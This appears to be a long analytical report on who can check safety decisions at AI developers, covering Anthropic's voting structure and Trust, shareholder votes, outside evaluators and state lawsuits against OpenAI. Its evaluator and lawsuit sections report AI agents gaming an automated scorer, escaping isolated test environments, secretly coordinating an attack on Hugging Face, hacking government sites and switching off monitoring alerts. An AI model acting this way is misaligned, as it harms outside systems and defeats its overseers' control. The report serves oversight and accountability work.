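| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
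| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

Each founder who remains at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide. Their 50.1% of the vote applies to the election of the other three directors and to any shareholder proposal. The share loses its power about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Amazon and Google can't gain votes by buying more Class N shares. If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, but the buyer's votes count only towards the 49.9%.

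The founders' control is much larger than their stake. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, including options and some shares that Dario Amodei can vote but doesn't own. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company's fully diluted value, which counts shares it may still have to issue. The Tech Portal puts that value at $1.5 trillion.

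Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release, its trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and have the new directors give the order. That could take longer than the release decision itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes one helpful feature of the original design, advance notice of certain important actions by the board.

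The Trust's majority on the board may also be less secure than it looks. Fried told the New York Times that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the Trust's four appointments, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). That would leave the Trust with three of seven directors, so in a serious dispute the deciding director might have to be someone the founders would accept. Fried thinks the changes "watered down" the Trust without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

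Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could also end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats such powers as a serious weakness, because Anthropic hadn't shown publicly that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Fried sees the same power as a strength, because he thinks trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for moderate changes and back off before they cause a crisis like OpenAI's.

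According to the blog thezvi's detailed review of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the Trust if employees support them. Employees hold Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which may favour people who care less about getting rich. But these employees still work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive.

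### What the Trust is known to have changed

The Trust has changed who sits on Anthropic's board. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026, it said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the Trust, suspects that this count included Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. If so, the majority was less independent than the announcement suggested. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's appointees, also left the board in May. By Kingston's count, that left three directors on each side until the company replaced him.

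It is much less clear that the Trust has changed a safety decision. Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and the Trust advises managers on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Such advice is private, so the public can't easily tell when managers followed it.

The biggest known test came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety policy. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for its models, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the previous policy, changes needed the board's approval in consultation with the Trust, so the Trust had a right to comment but no veto. Anthropic made the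 change seven weeks before it announced that the Trust's appointees were a majority of the board.

The trustees may have agreed with the new policy. If a careful company pauses alone while its rivals continue, it may only lose influence over how the technology develops, and even a trustee with no shares could find that argument persuasive. Or the trustees may have objected and lost. Either way, the Trust didn't preserve the company's most demanding safety commitment. Anthropic kept the new position in its prospectus, where, on thezvi's reading, it is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does.

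The trustees' expertise matters here too. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the fields the trustees should know. But in mid-2026 Kingston counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist, joined in October. Kingston worries that nobody among the three was a specialist in keeping AI systems under control. The board's own safety and risk committee has a similar profile. Its members when the company filed its prospectus were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

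People like these can ask whether managers have followed their own rules, and they may notice a conflict of interest more readily than an engineer. They would find it harder to tell whether a safety test was good enough. thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### Shareholder votes at the big technology companies

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. These proposals are usually advisory, so managers can ignore even one that passes. But a large vote in favor embarrasses managers and can reduce support for directors at the next board election.

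Investors began filing shareholder proposals about generative AI in 2023. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their AI tools would spread false information. The trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Amazon for a new board committee to deal with risks from AI. All four boards opposed the proposals, and none passed, according to the companies' reports to the US securities regulator.

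| Company and meeting | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and false information | about 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | about 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and false information | about 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and false information | about 18% |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate support among ordinary shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he voted against the proposal, more than 40% of the other votes supported it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 51% of the votes there. If they also voted against, more than a third of the other votes were in favour.

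The proposals also lost heavily at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder holds a majority, so founder control doesn't explain those results. The votes of large asset managers explain more. Vanguard, one of the largest shareholders in all four companies, reported supporting none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in 2024. Condon argued that funds that own the whole market should want companies to limit the harm they do to others. But in these votes, most such funds apparently either didn't see such a harm or didn't think a proposal would reduce it.

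Microsoft published a long report on its AI safeguards in May 2024, five months after its shareholders' vote, but it would probably have done so anyway, because it had promised the White House such a report in July 2023. The proposals were also a weak test of shareholders' influence over dangerous models, because they called for reports and a committee, and none called for a company to delay or withdraw a product.

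For years, investors warned Meta about child safety and activists raised it at annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Changing its policy earlier might have saved shareholders some of that money and protected some children, although a report or a new policy wouldn't necessarily have fixed the products. The activists couldn't have won a vote without Zuckerberg's consent, so the decision to respond was his alone.

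Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models and went public in June 2026. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, wrote to SpaceX that year to object to his voting control. SpaceX kept the arrangement and raised $85.7 billion, including proceeds from extra shares it sold after the initial offering.

Investors didn't use their power to refuse Anthropic's shares either. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of them asked about its governance. Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its proposed range. "You have to own it," Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital told the New York Times. "The question is at what price?" Some investors may have paid less because of the voting rules, but Anthropic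 still raised $81.3 billion from the sale. When so many others want to buy, a company can easily replace an investor who refuses shares over a safety condition.

### Is a developer safer when investors can't overrule its founders?

Anthropic tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt their returns, and its supporters count that in its favour. Shareholders who care only about money will often oppose a delay that would benefit the public, so taking away their votes makes such a delay easier. Underwood, who approves of the structure, expects the company to choose safety over profit when the two conflict. What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 supports this view, because investors used their influence to bring back a chief executive whom the directors no longer trusted.

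The opposite reading is that the founders have interests of their own that may bias their decisions. In the earlier model, a delay costs a developer's owners a net 1% of its value, or about $1.4 billion on $141 billion of shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which lowers their personal loss to about $280 million, but they may still want as much money as possible to give away. They have also spent years building the company and believe in its mission, so they may underestimate its risks in good faith. Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, told the New York Times that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

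Meta's experience suggests that investors sometimes ask for more care than a founder wants to take. Child safety had become a legal and financial risk to the company, so even investors who cared only about money had a reason to act. Founder control is most harmful in cases like that. It does less damage, and may help, when the harm would not cost the company money, because the investors whom the founder can outvote would probably have voted for speed. Catastrophic AI risk is mostly harm of this second kind, so the case for insulating a frontier developer from investors is stronger than the case for insulating a social media company.

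But keeping investors out doesn't make the founders careful. Anthropic's seven founders share power, so none of them can decide alone as Zuckerberg can. But they built the company together and have worked together for years, so someone outside the group still has to be able to stop them. At Anthropic, that job falls to the Trust. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the murkier parts of the structure is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. The founders control the ordinary votes and can help overrule a Trust appointment, and most of the staff work under them. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had stronger formal powers than the trustees have, but their decision to fire Sam Altman was reversed within a week.

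## Have outside evaluators changed safety decisions at AI developers?

Outside evaluators have no vote on a release, so they can change a safety decision only if managers, directors or the public act on what they find.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, including harmful ones such as cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developer. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, but some also assess a company's safety procedures, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is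 safe*.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and some free computing power. It admits that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. According to Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024), its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising in late 2024 and wanted philanthropists to make recurring commitments of at least $1 million.

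An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose its access, because an AI developer, unlike the factories in the Gujarat trial, can stop inviting an evaluator whose report it dislikes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, and people with the right expertise have often worked with the developers before.

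Developers also decide how long a test can last. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, so it had to test less than it had planned. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Contracts limit what evaluators can publish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about the results (METR 2026). When METR later tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Readers can't check whether a company with a right of approval removed anything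 important.

Evaluators would miss some risks even with unlimited time to test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

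### Four levels of assurance

An assessment deserves less confidence when the assessor had to accept a lot of information without checking it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an assessment deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking and can judge the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

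AAL-1 is the best that current practice offers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and let them rely less on the company's own statements. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out important deception by the company.

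Suppose a developer claims to monitor all of its most capable models. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitoring on one model and take the company's word about the others. At AAL-2, the auditor could check internal records and ask staff about the others, but only an AAL-4 audit would rule out the possibility that the company had hidden a model or falsified the records.

Staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations would get more work and better access if developers adopted the proposal. But the paper asks for rules that would constrain auditors, such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would check the auditors' work, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in the United States for firms that audit company accounts.

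### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat and get an automated scorer to accept the results, and they attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 of them still exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

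Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

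| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–13 July | The agents plan and carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI begins to require new monitoring whenever its Astra model uses tools |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest training run |
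| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their report, and OpenAI publishes its own with further safeguards |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

The outside investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. OpenAI invited them and set the terms, limiting them to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps in the data.

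Reading the agents' messages and files alone would take about 583 hours at 30 seconds each, but three people working ten hours a day have only 180 hours in six days. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had. Wijk said the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

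OpenAI had introduced the new monitoring and announced the pauses before METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared, so the report's publication can't have caused them. These decisions were expensive. The monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, which would add $100 million to a hypothetical $500 million training run. The investigators visited in July and August, so they may have shared findings with OpenAI before publication. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which had made the attack public, so OpenAI hardly needed an evaluator to persuade it to act.

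The safeguards that OpenAI announced on 26 August, including tighter limits on internet access, better-isolated test environments and faster escalation of security alerts, are harder to attribute. OpenAI described them in its own report, so it must have chosen them before the outside report came out. But it had given the investigators feedback on their report and could have taken ideas from it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*, but nothing public connects the restart with the investigators' findings.

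The investigators added to what the public knew. Their 91-page account revealed how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

Before the attack, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had contributed their most capable internal models to the study, along with a lot of non-public information. About two months later, OpenAI was still running an agent that could escape and wasn't monitoring it. The research may have improved other practices, but it didn't stop OpenAI from underestimating this risk.

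### Two reviews of a company's safeguards

METR and Redwood had more visible influence through a second project at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each organisation worked on site with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has since patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using.

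In this case outsiders apparently found faults that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI says it repaired them, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs. OpenAI had little reason to resist, because it was already expanding the monitoring system and could repair it without delaying a product.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Some secrecy makes sense, as it does with unpatched software flaws. But METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expect more openness in future evaluations.

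METR's 2025 review of a report by Anthropic had less chance of changing anything. In the report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 engaging in sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with every argument for it. It published the review in October, five months after Anthropic had released the model, so the review could influence only how Anthropic handled the model afterward and how it assessed later ones.

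### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside them for longer. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, as Gujarat's factories once paid their auditors. Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 to get more companies to use Anthropic's AI tools. If the evaluation earned Accenture $20 million a year and the joint business earned it $200 million (both figures are invented), a critical report that damaged the relationship could lose Accenture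 both, a total of $220 million a year, or eleven times what it earns from evaluating.

Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. According to NPR, Anthropic and Accenture didn't mention the possible conflict in their press releases. Faculty does bring an outside team, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. METR has begun to investigate incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

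OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the work also supports its commitments under a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
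| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is under discussion |
| Goodfire | Study how models work internally during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

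Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will examine models during training, testing and internal use, including the stages that tests of a finished model miss. METR can choose what to look for within the training run, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

But the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety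 rules.

Limits on assessors' conversations with employees may matter most. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem might well keep quiet under that rule. Staff at American nuclear plants have more chances to mention a concern to their resident inspectors in passing.

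The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, who doesn't judge whether that was fair but thinks the dismissals could discourage other staff from helping outsiders.

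One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. The published terms support their complaint about access, though as former employees they may hold a grudge.

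OpenAI responded to criticism of the terms by saying that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

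### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

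Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate picture of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it could block a report by the only embedded evaluator it has named. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But it had required approval of METR's post in June.

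The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, since an evaluator can't forget how one developer trains its models when working at another. One measure under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they work, which would make it harder for employees to speak freely. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would leave fewer evaluators available in a very small field. Outsiders also need some of these secrets to judge how dangerous a model is, so the two sides will keep arguing over redactions even if both act in good faith.

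More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter on the minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They want evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Apollo won some of this in its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings, but readers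 might never learn what the engineer said.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The ban is a large exception because the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. If Transluce found a similar danger in a model covered by the ban, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Evaluators may also hold back even when no formal rule requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Their caution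 is understandable, since they couldn't have investigated without an invitation, but readers can't be sure that a less dependent investigator would have written the same report.

### From access to decisions

Outside evaluators have most clearly changed what developers do by finding flaws that the developers then fixed. OpenAI says it patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring, just as it fixed the flaws that US government testers reported in 2025. In both cases, the company learned about problems it hadn't known of and could fix them without giving up much revenue.

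None of these cases shows an evaluator persuading a developer to delay or abandon a release. The July and August pauses came closest, but the attack is a better explanation for them than the outside report. Evaluators may have more influence than outsiders can see. For example, managers who expect an evaluator to find a problem might fix it or postpone the launch.

Late access makes outside evaluators less likely to change a developer's decisions. They often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. By then the company may have promised the model to customers and booked the computing capacity to run it. Acting on a worrying result in the last week would mean overturning those plans, while acting on the same result three months earlier might only mean changing how the company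 trains the model. Assessors embedded at the company could raise problems that early.

The November agreements are too recent to show whether they will change developers' safety decisions. But under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, will receive the unredacted report. The committee would also see the results on internal models that Transluce can't publish. Transluce can bring access disputes to the committee, and it plans to report publicly which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

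OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether to release a model, which none of the first four assessments covers. The two haven't yet agreed on the details.

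## Have regulators and courts changed safety decisions at AI developers?

Unlike outside evaluators, who need a developer's permission to look inside it, a state can make demands without the company's agreement. The attorneys general of two states had unusual influence over OpenAI in 2025 because the company also needed something from those states.

### The price of a restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. Under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

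Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with Jennings, California's Rob Bonta and nonprofit groups. In October, both attorneys general accepted, with conditions, a new plan that kept the nonprofit in control.

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

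In the earlier model, directors who follow the mission-only rule would ignore what a delay costs the owners. But the rule is hard to enforce, because a director who wants a quick release can nearly always find a reason that fits the mission, such as staying ahead of a less careful rival.

The agreement also gives California more information about OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The state gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. It can also hire experts to review such a deal at the Foundation's expense. However, the agreement doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report dangerous test results or security incidents.

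Some of the conditions have little to do with safety. The first requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, and the agreement's opening pages mention the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. State bank examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, and California had a similar reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

Even critics accept that the attorneys general changed the plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

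OpenAI's need for approval may have helped on child safety too. In September 2025, while the restructuring was under review, Jennings and Bonta warned the company about the risks ChatGPT posed to young people. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by its response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI in August, so the company already had a strong reason to act. OpenAI's response didn't satisfy other states, and by November 2026 at least eight were suing the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including children.

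### Two delays and an unreported danger

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 partly answers Weissman's objection. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. At other times, its requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

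This is the best public evidence that people outside a frontier developer's management have delayed its models. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and little is known about when the delays happened, why the committee wanted them or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The committee has had its main powers since September 2024, so the delays may have come before the states' agreement. If so, the attorneys general preserved a useful check that already existed.

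Not For Private Gain also assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 of its commitments to the states. It found that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed it was meeting another eight, because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken, including the mission-only rule. The assessors had opposed the restructuring, but they presumed compliance on many points they couldn't check.

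They found no sign that the committee has its own staff, even though its members are part-time directors. OpenAI also had until late October to name a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. In July it had instead appointed two people to both the Foundation's board and the company's, and each of them runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September may have met the requirement, if he stays off the company's board.

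The July attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the conditions. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee, which can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. Regular meetings with the state probably wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI didn't understand what its agents were doing.

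### California v. OpenAI

On 4 August 2026, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. He served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models when it trains and experiments with them. It also alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of these tests, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If the court accepts the account of what staff knew on 27 June, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen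 the danger.

The state also alleges that in June an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Even a less severe intrusion in June could have given OpenAI a useful warning before the July attack, if the company had understood it in time.

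Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. In the complaint, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. It could have done so without handing over the records that would settle the question.

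The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Neither claim depends on the 2025 agreement, although the state could have taken a dispute over that agreement to the same San Francisco court. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which the agreement relies on to keep the company safe.

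If California wins its lawsuit, OpenAI would have to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI announced measures of this kind in August, so an order might add few new safeguards. But it would prevent OpenAI from dropping them if they became expensive, and OpenAI would have to answer to a judge if they failed. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI said agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. This gives some reason to doubt the measures OpenAI has taken so far.

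Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. The public might learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

OpenAI adopted its August safeguards three months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them. The other states' letter arrived three days before OpenAI began to require new monitoring for its Astra model, but the attack had already given OpenAI enough reason to act. Official pressure may have had more effect on what the company disclosed. In late September, after Bonta had opened his investigation, OpenAI revealed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents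 involving its AI models*. OpenAI had found this in a review of its models' behaviour, which it might have carried out and published anyway.

Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the state now uses the company's own count of more than 80 incidents, which might lead another developer to count its incidents less carefully. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem if the penalty for hiding one were worse than the consequences of admitting it.

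### Two weeks of pressure over Grok

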